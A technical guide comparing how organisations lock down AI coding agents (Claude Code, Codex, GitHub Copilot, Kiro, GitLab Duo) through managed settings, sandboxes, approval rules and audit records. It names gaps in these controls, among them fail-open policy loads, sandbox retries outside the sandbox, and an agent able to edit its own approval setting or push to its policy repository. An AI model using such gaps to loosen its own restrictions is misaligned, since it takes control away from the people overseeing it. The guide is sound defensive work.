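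Applications that launch Claude Code can supply their own managed settings. Claude Code ignores these settings if an administrator has also supplied them, unless the administrator has chosen to merge the two sets.

### How long a change takes and where it does not arrive

How soon a new restriction reaches a running session depends on how the change is made. A changed settings file takes effect when Claude Code reloads it. A change to the operating-system policy can take 30 minutes after the device-management software delivers it, and a change in the web console can take an hour. A developer who restarts Claude Code normally gets the new policy sooner. An hour is acceptable for a routine policy change but too slow to stop an agent that is already doing damage.

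Some changes take longer to apply. Claude Code switches to a new default model only when the developer next starts it. If the server sends a hook, or a setting that could redirect network traffic, Claude Code needs the developer's consent before applying it in an interactive session, and exits if the developer refuses. Permission rules alone don't need consent, but if they arrive with something that does, Claude Code may hold back the whole set until the developer answers. An administrator can avoid this delay by sending an urgent deny rule separately.

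An administrator can require a minimum version of Claude Code, but Anthropic says this only prevents older versions from starting and does not end sessions that are already running. Someone who leaves a session open for weeks can keep using a version without the newer protections.

Some policies never reach certain sessions at all:

- **Anthropic's cloud.** Sessions that run there don't read the policy on a developer's machine, so they need server-managed settings.
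- **Cowork.** It never downloads the Claude Code policy from the web console. On the user's own machine it normally follows the operating-system policy and the managed files, but its remote sessions have no device policy to read.
- **Other model providers.** When developers use Claude through another company's cloud, Claude Code skips the download from Anthropic. The organisation has to use a device policy or run a gateway.
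- **Automated jobs.** A job may sign in with a key from Anthropic's developer console, which is a separate organisation from the company's Claude account. Anthropic says that settings made in the Claude account don't reach such a job.

Automated jobs are probably the easiest gap to overlook, because they run without anybody watching and the same company may own both accounts. Anthropic suggests having the job sign in with a token from the company's Claude account or putting a managed settings file on the machine that runs it.

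Managed settings also apply only to Claude Code. They do not cover other agents on the machine or a developer who uses the same model through a different program. An organisation with several agents needs to set each one's policy separately or apply the restriction through the agents' credentials or the network.

### What happens when the policy fails to load

If Claude Code can't download the server-managed settings at startup, it normally uses the copy from the last successful download. On a machine that has never downloaded them, it starts without them and warns the user, though it still applies any policy on the device. Even when the connection works, a first launch can run briefly without the server-managed settings. If that launch includes signing in, Claude Code waits up to five seconds for them. Otherwise, it opens the session immediately and the settings arrive a little later.

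Administrators can close this gap with `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh`, which makes Claude Code download a fresh copy of the policy before starting a session, and exit if the download fails. Once the server has delivered this setting, Claude Code saves it for later launches. The server can't deliver it in time for the first launch, so to cover that launch, an organisation also has to put the setting in the device policy or a managed file.

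Because this fails closed, nobody can start Claude Code in the affected sessions while Anthropic's server is unreachable. The sign-in commands still work, so users can log in again if an expired login caused the failure. Occasionally losing a morning of work is probably acceptable for a company that lets agents near production systems, but a small team working on a prototype may reasonably disagree.

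The setting applies only at startup and only to sessions that download server-managed settings. According to Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings*, the hourly refresh fails open, so a running session keeps its old policy if a later download fails. Clients that use an organisation's own gateway must reach it at startup even without the setting, but their hourly refresh fails open too. Anthropic can also require the policy at startup for Team and Enterprise logins.

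Claude Code won't start if a managed settings file has broken formatting, according to the current edition of Anthropic's documentation. An earlier edition said it would report the problem and carry on without the file. If the file is readable but one of its locks has an invalid value, Claude Code generally uses the strictest value. If it can't read a deny list at all, it doesn't apply the allow rules next to that list. Anthropic introduced this handling of invalid locks and lists in version 2.1.282.

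Some faults fail open. If the operating system refuses Claude Code access to the policy file and no other administrator source supplies a policy, sessions start without one. An administrator who sets the file's permissions too tightly could therefore disable the policy on every machine that receives the file. Anthropic says the status command reports the problem, but someone has to run it. Checking one machine before a wider rollout takes a minute and would catch the mistake. Invalid minimum-version requirements also fail open, which Anthropic says is deliberate.

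### What the rules do not cover

Permission rules have a documented limit that no setting in this system removes. Command rules check only the text of a command. File rules cover Claude Code's own file tools and the file commands it recognises, but not every program that might open a file. The check for deletions of critical directories can also miss some commands. Anthropic directs users to the sandbox for restrictions that must hold however an action comes about.

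Claude Code adds the paths and internet domains in its permission rules to the sandbox's own lists, so a file rule can also limit which files commands can reach. A directory like .git still needs both controls, because the file tools run outside the sandbox.

When the sandbox is on, commands inside it run without approval by default, even if an ask rule covers the whole shell tool, on the reasoning that the sandbox already contains them. An ask rule for a specific command, such as "git push", still produces a prompt. Teams that turn on the sandbox should therefore check whether they rely on the general rule.

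By default, when a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code can run it again outside, and an existing allow rule or bypassPermissions can approve that second attempt without a prompt. Anthropic offers a strict sandbox mode that prevents these retries. An administrator who relies on the sandbox to keep a directory read-only should turn on strict mode through managed settings, because otherwise a blocked command could still write to the directory once the second attempt is approved.

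## OpenAI Codex: administrator requirements and read-only directories

Claude Code starts from permission rules in the harness, and a team can add a sandbox. OpenAI's Codex starts with a sandbox that limits the agent's commands from the beginning of a session, and most approval requests come up only when the agent tries to exceed those limits. An administrator therefore has two settings to lock, one for the sandbox and one for approvals, and locking only one can leave a large gap.

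### Sandbox mode and approval policy

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate settings. The sandbox mode controls what a command can do, such as where it can write and whether it can use the network, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask for approval.

Codex has three sandbox modes. In `read-only`, the agent can read files but needs approval to change them. In `workspace-write`, it can edit files and run commands freely in the workspace, which is the current directory plus temporary directories such as /tmp. It has no network access in this mode unless the user turns that on. The third mode, `danger-full-access`, removes the sandbox. Codex recommends `workspace-write` for folders under version control and `read-only` for others.

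The approval policy has four possible values, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*.

| Approval policy | When Codex asks |
|---|---|
| `untrusted` | Before any command except reads that it knows to be safe |
| `on-request` | When an action needs approval, for example to use the network or edit files outside the workspace |
| `never` | Never |
| `granular` | For the categories of request that the user has kept; Codex rejects the others automatically |

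The name `never` is misleading, because the policy's effect depends on the sandbox. With `read-only`, the agent can only read files, since it can't ask for an exception. OpenAI lists this combination for automated jobs that only need to read. With full access, the agent can do almost anything the user's account can do, without asking. One command-line option, nicknamed "yolo", selects both `never` and full access.

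Codex can also ask for approval before calling connected apps, even when no file or command is involved. It always asks if a tool is labeled destructive. The tool supplies that label, so the protection depends on the label being accurate.

### Read-only directories inside the workspace

Even in `workspace-write`, some of the workspace stays read-only. Codex protects three paths:

- **`.git`**, whether it is a directory or a small file that points to a Git directory elsewhere. In the second case, Codex protects the real directory too.
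- **`.agents`**, if it exists as a directory.
- **`.codex`**, if it exists as a directory. A project can keep its own Codex settings there.

The protection covers everything inside these directories. For `.agents` and `.codex`, it is documented only for directories that already exist, so a team that relies on it should create both in advance.

The operating system enforces the read-only status. On macOS, Codex runs commands under Seatbelt, Apple's sandbox. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap, which controls what parts of the file system a program can see and change, and seccomp, which limits what a program can request from the operating system. On Windows, Codex uses a Windows-specific sandbox, or the Linux one when it runs under the Windows Subsystem for Linux.

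Under the default settings, the agent has to ask before committing, because commits write to `.git`, which is read-only. If the user lets the command leave the sandbox, that protection no longer applies to it, so the user should read the whole command, not just the word "commit". Under `never`, the agent can't ask, so the commit fails unless a rule already allows the command outside the sandbox.

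Codex's list of protected paths is much shorter than Anthropic's. It omits the settings of code editors and package managers, so an agent can edit them if they are in the workspace. Shell start-up files are less of a concern because they are normally in the user's home directory, outside the workspace. But Codex protects its three paths more firmly. Its sandbox blocks the write, and the agent needs a separate approval to leave the sandbox, whereas Claude Code's Manual mode prompts the user.

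The sandbox doesn't work in some containers because they block the operating-system features it needs. In that case, OpenAI advises letting the container provide the isolation and running Codex inside it with full access. The three directories are then no longer read-only, and OpenAI warns that a malicious project could send out anything in the container, including Codex's own credentials. It recommends this arrangement only for code the user trusts.

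### Requirements and managed defaults

A developer can normally change both the sandbox mode and the approval policy. OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, in a copy from June 2026, describes two ways an administrator can influence them. Requirements, set in a file called requirements.toml (TOML is a plain-text format for settings), are limits that users can't override. Managed defaults are starting values that users can change.

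If a developer chooses a value that the requirements forbid, Codex switches to a permitted one and notifies the developer. According to OpenAI's guide to team configuration, the interface also stops people from selecting a conflicting value.

Managed defaults override the developer's own settings file and command-line options when Codex starts. The developer can change them during a session, and Codex restores them at the next start. An organisation can use them to encourage sensible habits, but they don't prevent a developer from choosing other settings while Codex is running.

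For compatibility with older versions, Codex treats an approval policy or sandbox mode in managed_config.toml, the file for managed defaults, as a requirement that permits only that value. An administrator who means to suggest a setting may therefore impose it. The change note *feat: migrate to new constraint-based loading strategy* calls the system-wide copy of this file deprecated and names requirements.toml and a system-wide config.toml as its replacements. Using those two files avoids the confusion because each has only one purpose.

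Requirements can also cover much more than the two main settings. An administrator can:

- make chosen files unreadable, for example those that hold passwords
- limit Codex to approved MCP servers, which are programs that connect an agent to outside tools and data
- turn off features such as browser control
- require hooks that run the organisation's own checks

On Windows outside the Linux subsystem, a ban on reading a file covers Codex's file tools but not programs started from the shell. Codex enforces the settings for a required hook but doesn't deliver the hook's script, so the administrator has to install it on every machine separately.

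### A short example

The following file excludes the "never ask" policy and full access, forbids one command and forces a prompt for another.

```toml
allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]
allowed_approval_policies = ["untrusted", "on-request"]

[rules]
prefix_rules = [
  { pattern = [{ token = "rm" }], decision = "forbidden",
    justification = "A person deletes files here." },
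  { pattern = [{ token = "git" }, { token = "push" }], decision = "prompt",
    justification = "A person checks each push." },
]
```

The first line leaves out `danger-full-access`, so no developer can turn off the sandbox. The second lists only the approval values that the organisation accepts, which leaves out `never` and the granular policy. A developer who starts Codex with the "yolo" option gets a permitted combination of settings instead, and a notice.

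Codex compares the start of each command the agent tries to run with the patterns in the rules. It blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting files on macOS and Linux, and asks for approval before running `git push`, whatever options follow.

The ban on `rm` doesn't protect files, because other programs can delete them. OpenAI's sample rule forbids `rm` and recommends a Git command that also deletes files, so the rule seems meant to steer the agent towards a safer tool. To protect particular files from deletion, an administrator needs the sandbox.

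The rule on `git push` does not guarantee human review either. Codex has an automatic reviewer that can handle eligible approval requests if the user or the organisation turns it on. To require human approval, an administrator should also set the list of allowed reviewers to "user" alone, then check that the prompt appears.

Excluding the `never` approval policy can disrupt automated jobs, for which OpenAI otherwise recommends it. Codex allows different sandbox modes for different host names, but not different approval policies. OpenAI also warns that a host name doesn't prove which device is connecting. An organisation with many automated jobs may do better to exclude only full access. The agent can then run without prompts but can't leave the sandbox, except to run commands that a rule already allows.

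### Why an administrator's rule cannot say "allow"

Developers can write their own command rules, with three possible decisions: allow, prompt and forbidden. An administrator's rules in requirements.toml can use only prompt and forbidden. If several rules match a command, Codex applies the most restrictive decision.

Codex applies whichever rule is stricter, the administrator's or the developer's. In the example, the administrator's rule requires a prompt before `git push`. If the developer's rule allows the command, Codex still prompts, and if the developer's rule forbids it, Codex refuses.

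An administrator's "allow" would serve little purpose in this system. Any stricter rule would override it, so it couldn't guarantee that a command runs. Without a stricter rule, it would grant a permission, often to run a command outside the sandbox, in a file meant for setting limits. An organisation that wants to approve harmless commands in advance can distribute ordinary rules instead.

Codex handles apps the same way. In *cloud requirements*, canvrno-oai explains that a requirement can force an app off but can't turn it on if a developer has turned it off.

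According to OpenAI's guide to rules, an ordinary rule that doesn't state a decision counts as "allow", so somebody who writes a rule for a dangerous command and forgets that field has approved the command. Rules in the administrator's requirements.toml must state a decision. Codex can also propose a new rule when it asks for approval, and OpenAI advises users to check how broadly the proposed rule would match. A rule for every command that begins with `git` allows far more than one for `git status`.

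### Cloud, device and system files

Requirements can reach a machine from three places. In the order that Codex gives them priority, they are:

1. the organisation's ChatGPT workspace, for people signed in on a Business or Enterprise plan
2. a macOS profile that device-management software installs
3. a requirements.toml file in a system directory

Codex combines these layers field by field. If the workspace sets the permitted sandbox modes, the lower layers can't change that field, even if the workspace has set it to an empty list. If the workspace doesn't set approval policies, the macOS profile or the system file can set them.

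This preserves deny lists that Claude Code's first-wins default can discard. But Codex takes the value from the highest layer, even when a lower layer is stricter. If the workspace permits full access for a group of testers, a stricter list on their machines has no effect. Claude Code's optional merging handles this case better because it uses the strictest value of each lock.

Only people with Codex administrator permission can edit the workspace's policies, but anyone with administrator rights on the machine can usually edit the system file. Claude Code's managed files have the same weakness.

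Only Codex users who sign in with ChatGPT on an eligible plan receive the workspace's requirements, so a job that signs in with an OpenAI API key needs a policy on the machine itself. Anthropic's server-managed settings have a similar gap.

### When only the first group policy applies

An administrator can set different requirements for different groups in the workspace. According to the June documentation, a person in several groups gets only the first matching policy. Codex doesn't fill in that policy's missing fields from the next one.

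Take a developer who belongs to two groups, Mobile and All Developers, with Mobile first in the list.

| Field | Mobile (first match) | All Developers (second match) | What the workspace applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval policies | Only `on-request` | Not set | Only `on-request` |
| Sandbox modes | Not set | `read-only` and `workspace-write` | Nothing |

Whoever wrote the second policy meant to exclude full access for every developer. This developer can still choose it, unless the macOS profile or the system file forbids it, because Codex never reads the second policy. This is easy to miss because fields carry over between layers but not between groups. Repeating every important limit in every group's policy prevents the problem, though it is tedious.

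By November 2026, OpenAI had changed the system. According to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, several policies can apply to the same person, and Codex processes them from top to bottom. If one policy leaves a field as "Not configured", the value comes from another applicable policy or the product's default. In the example, the developer would now get the sandbox limit from the second policy.

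The old gap can still appear if an administrator marks a policy "Stops after match". Codex then skips every policy below it, including the workspace baseline, where an organisation would normally put its general restrictions. The administrator can preview a person's combined policy before saving it. Previewing it for somebody in several groups is the quickest way to find a missing limit.

A new restriction may not undo an earlier choice. According to the November page, an administrator can stop people from enabling a macOS feature called locked computer use, but this doesn't turn it off where somebody has already enabled it.

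### When the requirements do not arrive

Codex keeps a local copy of the workspace's requirements so that it doesn't have to download them at every start. The copy expires after one hour, according to *cloud requirements* (gt-oai, 2026), a note on the February change that introduced it. Codex signs the copy and ignores it if the signature is wrong, the copy has expired, or it belongs to another user. According to the note, the signature guards against unsophisticated tampering, but OpenAI doesn't intend it to stop a determined user. Anthropic describes its server-managed settings similarly.

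If Codex has no valid copy of the requirements, it tries to download them, several times if necessary. If no attempt succeeds, Codex fails open and "continues without the managed requirements layer", according to the June documentation. A new laptop with a poor connection could therefore start with no workspace limits, although any policy on the device would still apply.

Codex's published code contradicts this. A change on 27 February 2026 made the command-line version fail closed, and the developers planned to extend this behavior to the other versions. In later code, Codex tries to fetch the requirements up to five times within 15 seconds. If it still has none for a Business or Enterprise account, it reports an error and doesn't load its configuration.

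The code change came more than three months before the June copy of the documentation, so OpenAI most likely hadn't updated the text. That isn't certain for every version, because in late May OpenAI again reworked how Codex loads cloud settings. An organisation can check its own version by blocking the connection on a test machine that has no saved copy of the settings, and then starting Codex. Whatever the result, the most important limits should also be in the device policy, which doesn't depend on a download, so they don't need an equivalent of Claude Code's fail-closed option.

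A successful download can still be too slow for an emergency. OpenAI says that saved requirements apply "immediately for matching users", but a machine that starts Codex with a valid local copy uses that copy first. The May rework lets the workspace send ordinary settings as well as requirements. *Add cloud-managed config layer support* (joeflorencio-openai, 2026) says that Codex fetches these as snapshots and that the change doesn't add live reloading. Changing requirements or settings is therefore not a dependable way to restrain an agent in the middle of a task. Somebody has to end the session, or another control has to cut the agent's access.

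### How OpenAI configures Codex for its own staff

In its May 2026 account, OpenAI says it combines workspace requirements, macOS profiles and local requirements files. The combination gives the company a common baseline and lets it test different settings on particular teams.

The firmest limit is on the sandbox, where the requirements permit only `read-only` and `workspace-write`, so employees can't give Codex full access. Web searches must use OpenAI's stored index of pages instead of fetching live ones, which reduces the risk of prompt injection. The network policy lets Codex reach expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. In the published sample, the permitted list includes OpenAI's own domains and a Microsoft login page, and the blocked list includes a text-sharing site.

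Within those limits, OpenAI removes many interruptions. Its rules let Codex run some common commands outside the sandbox without approval, such as those for viewing proposed code changes on GitHub or reading logs from Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines. The rules name individual subcommands, so permission to read logs doesn't include permission to delete anything. Other requests to act outside the sandbox go to the automatic reviewer first.

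OpenAI also requires employees to sign in through ChatGPT, in the company's own workspace. This keeps their use under the workspace's controls and makes it visible in the company's compliance logs. It also prevents employees from missing the workspace's requirements by signing in another way.

The published extract does not limit the approval policy. This is reasonable once full access is unavailable, because an agent that can't ask for permission mostly has to stay inside the sandbox.

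OpenAI is more permissive in adding `~/development`, a folder where a developer might keep many projects, to the places where Codex can write. An agent working on one project can then edit the others without asking. OpenAI documents that `.git` is read-only at the top of each writable folder, but doesn't say whether this also applies to repositories further down. A company that copies this setting should test whether `.git` is read-only in those repositories too, or give Codex access to one project at a time.

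OpenAI's account is a useful worked example from the company that knows the product best, but it gives no figures on how often these controls stopped a harmful action or got in the way of a harmless one.

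## GitHub Copilot, Kiro and GitLab Duo: approval set by the organisation

An organisation that relies on approval prompts has to stop developers and their agents from switching the prompts off. For this control, GitHub Copilot reads a policy that the organisation usually keeps in a repository, Kiro reads a protected file on each machine, and GitLab Duo has a settings page for each group of projects.

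### The automatic-approval setting in VS Code

GitHub Copilot is a coding agent that runs in several programs, including Microsoft's code editor VS Code and a command-line version called Copilot CLI. According to VS Code's *Use tools in chat*, the setting `chat.tools.global.autoApprove` disables all manual approvals for tools and terminal commands in every workspace. A developer who turns it on for a throwaway project therefore loses the prompts in every other project too. VS Code can also skip approvals for a single session, which does less harm if the developer forgets about it.

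In 2025, Microsoft patched a vulnerability that let an agent change its own approval setting. A patch closes one route, but the more general remedy is to keep the setting where the agent can't edit it. The developer's own files are a poor place for it, because the agent often runs under the developer's account.

### Copilot's enterprise setting

In June 2026, GitHub gave administrators a way to take the choice away from developers. As GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* explains, an administrator can ban "bypass mode", in which Copilot skips its permission prompts. The policy needs only one setting:

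```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable"
  }
}
```

The file is usually at `copilot/managed-settings.json` in a repository named `.github-private`. According to GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings*, the feature is for enterprise owners, who administer a company's whole GitHub account. They change the policy by pushing a new version of the file to the repository's default branch, so in practice anyone with permission to push or merge there can also change the policy.

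In August, GitHub (2026) suggested making the repository visible to everyone in the enterprise so that developers can propose changes. This is a sensible way to collect requests, provided few people can accept them. The enterprise should require a review for every change to that branch and ensure that agents' access tokens don't allow them to push to it. An agent that could push there could loosen its own policy, which would repeat the 2025 problem.

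An organisation can also deliver the policy through device-management software or as a file on each machine. GitHub (2026) requires the root account to own that file and does not allow other users to write to it. If the sources set different values for bypass mode, the strictest one applies. A careless edit in the repository therefore can't cancel a ban set on the device, though it could under Claude Code's first-wins rule.

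### What the ban leaves open

With the ban in place, Copilot CLI ignores the options that approve everything, and VS Code turns off its global setting. But according to the November copy of GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*, the ban does not affect "assisted permissions", a mode that can run safe commands without manual approval. Read-only operations and actions that match an allow rule can also go ahead without a prompt. GitHub's July instructions were therefore too broad in stating that a person would review each command, file access and web request.

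Administrators can turn off assisted permissions with a second setting. For a particular action, such as `git push`, they can add a managed ask rule, which requires a new approval every time. Bypass mode, hooks and earlier saved approvals cannot satisfy it. Once a managed source contains any permission rule, however, Copilot asks about every supported operation that no rule matches. Adding a single ban may therefore create many new prompts, and administrators can limit these by also adding allow rules for routine work.

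Changes to the policy reach developers within about an hour, or sooner if they restart Copilot. If a policy download fails, Copilot CLI can normally fall back on an older saved copy. GitHub's `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` setting prevents this, much like Claude Code's setting of the same name. Copilot CLI also treats any value it doesn't recognise for the bypass setting as "disable", so a typing error there fails closed.

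### Which Copilot clients obey

At first the ban applied only in Copilot CLI and VS Code. In July, GitHub (2026) extended managed settings to the Copilot desktop app and the cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's servers. It warned that any client the policy doesn't cover is a gap.

Cloud sessions still support different settings depending on whether they run in a sandbox or on GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. Assigning an issue to Copilot currently starts a session on GitHub Actions, so teams that work this way should check which settings Actions supports.

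VS Code is harder to govern because it can run several agent harnesses. *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* explains that the Claude and Codex integrations in VS Code can't enforce Copilot's managed settings, so both are disabled by default wherever those settings apply. Since version 1.147, an administrator can re-enable them, but they then run without Copilot's managed permission and sandbox controls.

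The same policy can have different effects in different harnesses. One VS Code policy lets an administrator mark a tool as ineligible for automatic approval. In the older Local harness, the user must then approve each use of that tool. In the Copilot harness, the same policy only stops the user from choosing "Allow all" for the session, and assisted permissions or a saved approval can still let the tool run. Microsoft plans to remove the Local harness by February 2027. An organisation that moves to the Copilot harness could lose a required approval without anyone changing the policy. Following VS Code's advice to try a harmless forbidden action in each harness would reveal the difference.

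Settings that come from GitHub's server also depend on the developer's account. A developer with Copilot licences from two organisations has to select the right one under "Usage billed to", or they may not receive the enterprise's policy. If the ban is set on the device as well, it doesn't depend on that choice.

### Kiro's administrator policy

Kiro, the agent involved in the AWS interruption, reads its administrator policy from a file on the machine. On a Mac, the file is `/Library/Application Support/Kiro/managed-settings.json`. According to Kiro, changing the file requires administrator or root access, so neither a standard user nor an agent running under that user's account can edit it. Kiro's editor and command-line version both read the file only at startup, so a new rule doesn't apply to an agent in the middle of a task.

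An administrator's rule in Kiro can deny an action or require an approval prompt but can't allow anything, much like the restrict-only command rules in Codex. Kiro compares the rule with the developer's own rules and applies the strictest result. It does the same when the program that starts a session requests a preset group of permissions, so an "allow" in the preset can't override the administrator.

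Suppose a developer has grown tired of approving calls to MCP servers and has written a personal rule that allows them all. The administrator then deploys this policy:

```json
{
  "rules": [
    { "capability": "mcp", "effect": "ask" }
  ]
}
```

The agent tries to close a ticket in the company's issue tracker through an MCP server. The developer's rule would let the call run at once, but the administrator's rule is stricter, so Kiro asks the developer to confirm the call. The administrator's rule covers every MCP call, so Kiro asks again at the next one, even if it only reads a ticket. If the developer's rule denied MCP calls instead, Kiro would block the call without asking.

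Under this rule, the prompt goes to the same developer who wanted to allow everything, and that developer can accept it each time. The administrator can't use the rule to choose who answers.

Administrators can exempt some files or websites from a rule. Kiro then applies the developer's own rules, which may allow the action or require the agent to ask first. One of Kiro's sample policies forbids the agent to write to the user's home directory, but exempts the directory that holds Kiro's own configuration, so whether the agent can edit that configuration depends on the developer's rules. Such an edit wouldn't change the administrator's restrictions, which are stored elsewhere, but an organisation that copies the sample should consider adding an ask rule for the exempted directory.

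Most mistakes in the policy file fail closed. If the formatting is broken, a field name is unknown or a rule tries to allow something, Kiro rejects the whole file and denies every tool call until somebody fixes or removes it. If a rule names an unknown capability, however, Kiro skips that rule with a warning and loads the others, so that older versions can use newer policies. A misspelt capability therefore removes one restriction and lets work continue. This is easier to miss than a rejected file, so an administrator should test each ban before deploying the file widely.

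### GitLab Duo's tool governance

GitLab is a platform where teams store, review and release code, and GitLab Duo is its set of AI features, including agents. Until version 19.1, an agent active in a project could use any of its tools without further review. That version, released on 18 June 2026, added a beta feature that lets administrators require approval for individual tools (GitLab, 2026).

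GitLab's *Agent tool governance* divides tools into those that read information, those that create or change something, and those that delete. By default, read tools run without approval, while write and delete tools need it. An administrator can set any tool to Always Allow, Always Ask or Always Deny. Denied tools aren't shown to the agent, so it can't ask to use them.

According to the same documentation, GitLab also takes the user's role into account. But the set-up instructions only show how to choose a mode for each tool, not for each role. A company that wants looser rules for senior engineers than for contractors would need to check that its version supports this.

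The documentation also gives two different defaults for a tool without a rule. In one passage, the defaults for read, write and delete tools apply, while in another the default is Always Allow. Administrators can avoid this uncertainty for write and delete tools by setting a mode for each one.

### What read, write and delete miss

Sorting tools into three categories makes the rules quick to set up and can give a new tool a reasonable default before anyone has studied it. But the categories group actions by type, regardless of their consequences. GitLab's *New MCP tools help platform teams scale automation* (2026) lists tools that post comments and one that merges a proposed change into a project's code, which it does immediately unless the agent chooses otherwise. Both kinds of tool count as writes because they modify something, but a bad merge can do far more damage than a bad comment.

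Setting a mode for each tool helps only when the tool does one thing. One review tool in the same list can both post comments and approve changes, so an administrator who allows it to let agents comment freely also lets them give approvals. Another tool can start, retry, cancel or rename a pipeline, which is an automated series of jobs that builds, tests or releases software. Its single mode covers both renaming a pipeline, which is trivial, and starting one, which may release new code to customers.

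The categories also don't distinguish actions by their target, so an edit to a test project and an edit to a payment system both count as writes. GitLab allows projects to have their own stricter rules, which solves this only if the two systems are in separate projects.

Read-only tools can also expose sensitive information. By default they run without a prompt, and the new tools let an agent retrieve job logs and details of security vulnerabilities. A team with sensitive logs may want to set those tools to Always Ask, or use an access token that can't read the logs.

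### A beta with gaps in enforcement

GitLab has changed both the feature and its description since the launch. In June, GitLab's *Agent tool governance* listed flows (multi-step automated tasks) as covered by the rules. By July, the documentation excluded flows that run in CI/CD runners, the machines that execute a project's automated jobs. The configured modes have no effect there, and the runner's own permissions apply. This gap is serious because such flows can run with nobody watching.

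In September, GitLab extended the rules to outside agents that connect through its MCP server. The Japanese edition of the announcement, GitLab's *プラットフォームチームの自動化を支える新しいMCPツール* (2026), still described the governance feature as a beta. GitLab (2026) announced version 19.6 on 19 November. It added scheduled background flows, also in beta, each of which uses a dedicated account with limited permissions. Those permissions matter more than the approval rules if the flow runs in a CI/CD runner and GitLab hasn't closed the July gap.

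The rules have also failed on developers' own machines. GitLab's *Governance tool rules (Ai::ToolRule) are not applied to Duo Agent Platform*, an entry in its public issue tracker, reported that they had no effect on approvals in command-line and editor chat sessions. GitLab wrote a fix, but GitLab's *[FF] duo_workflow_local_tool_governance* shows that the fix was still off by default in August. The same entry describes an error that can cause GitLab to drop an administrator's denials, although GitLab promises in its documentation that the agent gets no tools if the rules can't be resolved. Until GitLab confirms that it has fixed these problems, an organisation shouldn't rely on this feature alone to prevent a destructive action.

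### Who holds the switch

| Product | Who holds the switch | Can a project owner loosen it? |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Enterprise owners, anyone else who can change the policy repository, or administrators of the device | Not the ban on bypass mode; a team can replace other permission rules if the enterprise permits it |
| Kiro | Administrators of the machine | No, unless the owner also administers the machine |
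| GitLab Duo | Owners of the top-level group | No; maintainers and owners of a project can only make the group's rules stricter |

GitLab's division of power is the best of the three in theory, because the people who run a sensitive project can add restrictions without waiting for a central administrator but can't remove the ones they inherit. Kiro's is the simplest, but it depends on the file being on every machine and on developers not having administrator rights.

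Copilot lets the enterprise decide which rules its teams may replace. A team's list replaces the enterprise's list for that type of rule instead of adding to it, so a team that writes its own deny list can drop an enterprise ban by leaving it out. The enterprise should put its most important bans where teams can't override them.

None of these settings alone requires a second person's approval. GitLab's September announcement describes writes as waiting for a reviewer chosen by the team, but according to its documentation, the approval prompt goes to the person using the agent. An organisation that wants someone else to approve needs a separate check on the result. GitLab 19.6 has such a check for certain security flaws. A group policy blocks a change with a critical vulnerability until a designated approver signs off.

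## Records of who changed a setting and who approved an action

The public accounts of the AWS interruption don't establish whether anyone approved Kiro's actions. An organisation investigating its own agent needs logs that show whether someone approved an action. A policy's edit history isn't enough, because it shows which rules an administrator set, not what happened in a particular session.

### The four records

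An investigator needs four records, which products often keep in different places:

- **The policy change** shows who edited a rule, when, and how the rule read before. Without it, an investigator can find that a rule was weak on the day of an incident but not whether somebody had recently weakened it.
- **The policy in force** shows which rules the harness was applying in a given session. Without it, nobody can tell an agent that got past a rule from one whose harness never received the rule.
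- **The approval decision** shows whether a person, a rule or an automatic reviewer let the action through. Without it, an action that somebody approved looks the same as one that ran without a prompt.
- **The action** shows what the agent did and whether it succeeded. Without it, an approval proves only that somebody agreed to something.

### What Claude Code records

Claude Code's records come from two main systems. One is the Compliance API, which Anthropic runs and from which a customer's software can retrieve activity records. The other is a system the customer runs, which receives events from Claude Code through OpenTelemetry, a standard format for exporting logs. This export is off until somebody configures it.

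| Record | Where it appears | Main fields |
|---|---|---|
| Policy change | Audit event, through the Compliance API or a downloadable audit log | Type of change, account and device, references to the old and new values |
| Policy in force | `managed_settings_resolved` event in OpenTelemetry | Sources of the managed settings and how Claude Code combined them |
| Approval decision | `tool_decision` event in OpenTelemetry | Tool, acceptance or rejection, and source of the decision |
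| Action | `tool_result` event in OpenTelemetry | Tool, success or failure, duration and, if the organisation chooses, the command |

#### Policy changes

Anthropic tells customers to ask their account team for access to the audit events for settings changes. Each event contains references to the old and new values, so an organisation should also keep its own copy of every version of the policy. The Compliance API covers much more than Claude Code. Anthropic's *Query compliance activities* lists more than 600 types of event, including separate ones for allowing and forbidding Cowork's "Act without asking" mode.

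According to Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration*, activity records become available within a minute and last six years. Recording starts only when the organisation enables the Compliance API, and with one narrow exception Anthropic can't supply earlier events. An organisation that enables it only after an incident will generally lack these records for the changes that led up to the incident. The downloadable audit log is a weaker substitute because it is a spreadsheet file that reaches back only a limited time, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API*.

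Those audit events don't cover edits to settings files on a developer's machine. For these, Claude Code offers a ConfigChange hook, a script that runs when another program or an editor changes a settings file during a session. Anthropic's hooks guide includes an example that logs each change. The hook also covers the administrator's managed settings file, but Anthropic says it doesn't run when server-managed settings arrive, or when a device-management profile or registry policy changes. It also doesn't run for edits made while no session is open. The organisation has to get the history of a profile from its device-management software.

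#### The policy in force

Claude Code 2.1.274 and later can export an event about the managed settings a session is using. It sends one at startup, another if the settings change, and another if a policy stops the session. By default, the event lists the sources of the settings but not the settings themselves. The list includes sources that Claude Code skipped, so it can show that the policy on the device isn't in effect.

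An administrator can add a redacted copy of the policy to the records, along with a digest, which is a short code computed from the full text. The digest is more useful because the redacted copy shows a rule on `git push` only as a rule on the shell tool. Sessions with the same digest have the same managed policy, and an administrator who has kept the old versions can compute their digests and look for a match. Neither the copy nor the digest covers rules that the developer or the project has added.

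#### Approvals and actions

The approval event records whether a decision came from a person, a hook or Claude Code acting without a prompt. It labels decisions that Claude Code made without a prompt "config". According to Anthropic, that label covers permission rules, the permission mode and earlier approvals, and the event doesn't show which one applied. The automatic reviewer has no label of its own, so its approvals probably appear as "config" too. A separate event records each change of mode, which can help an investigator work out whether auto mode was on.

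By default, the action event leaves out the command, so a push and a harmless directory listing both appear as uses of the shell tool. An investigator can identify a push from these events only if the organisation had turned on detailed logging. But detailed logging records whole commands, including any passwords or customer data they contain.

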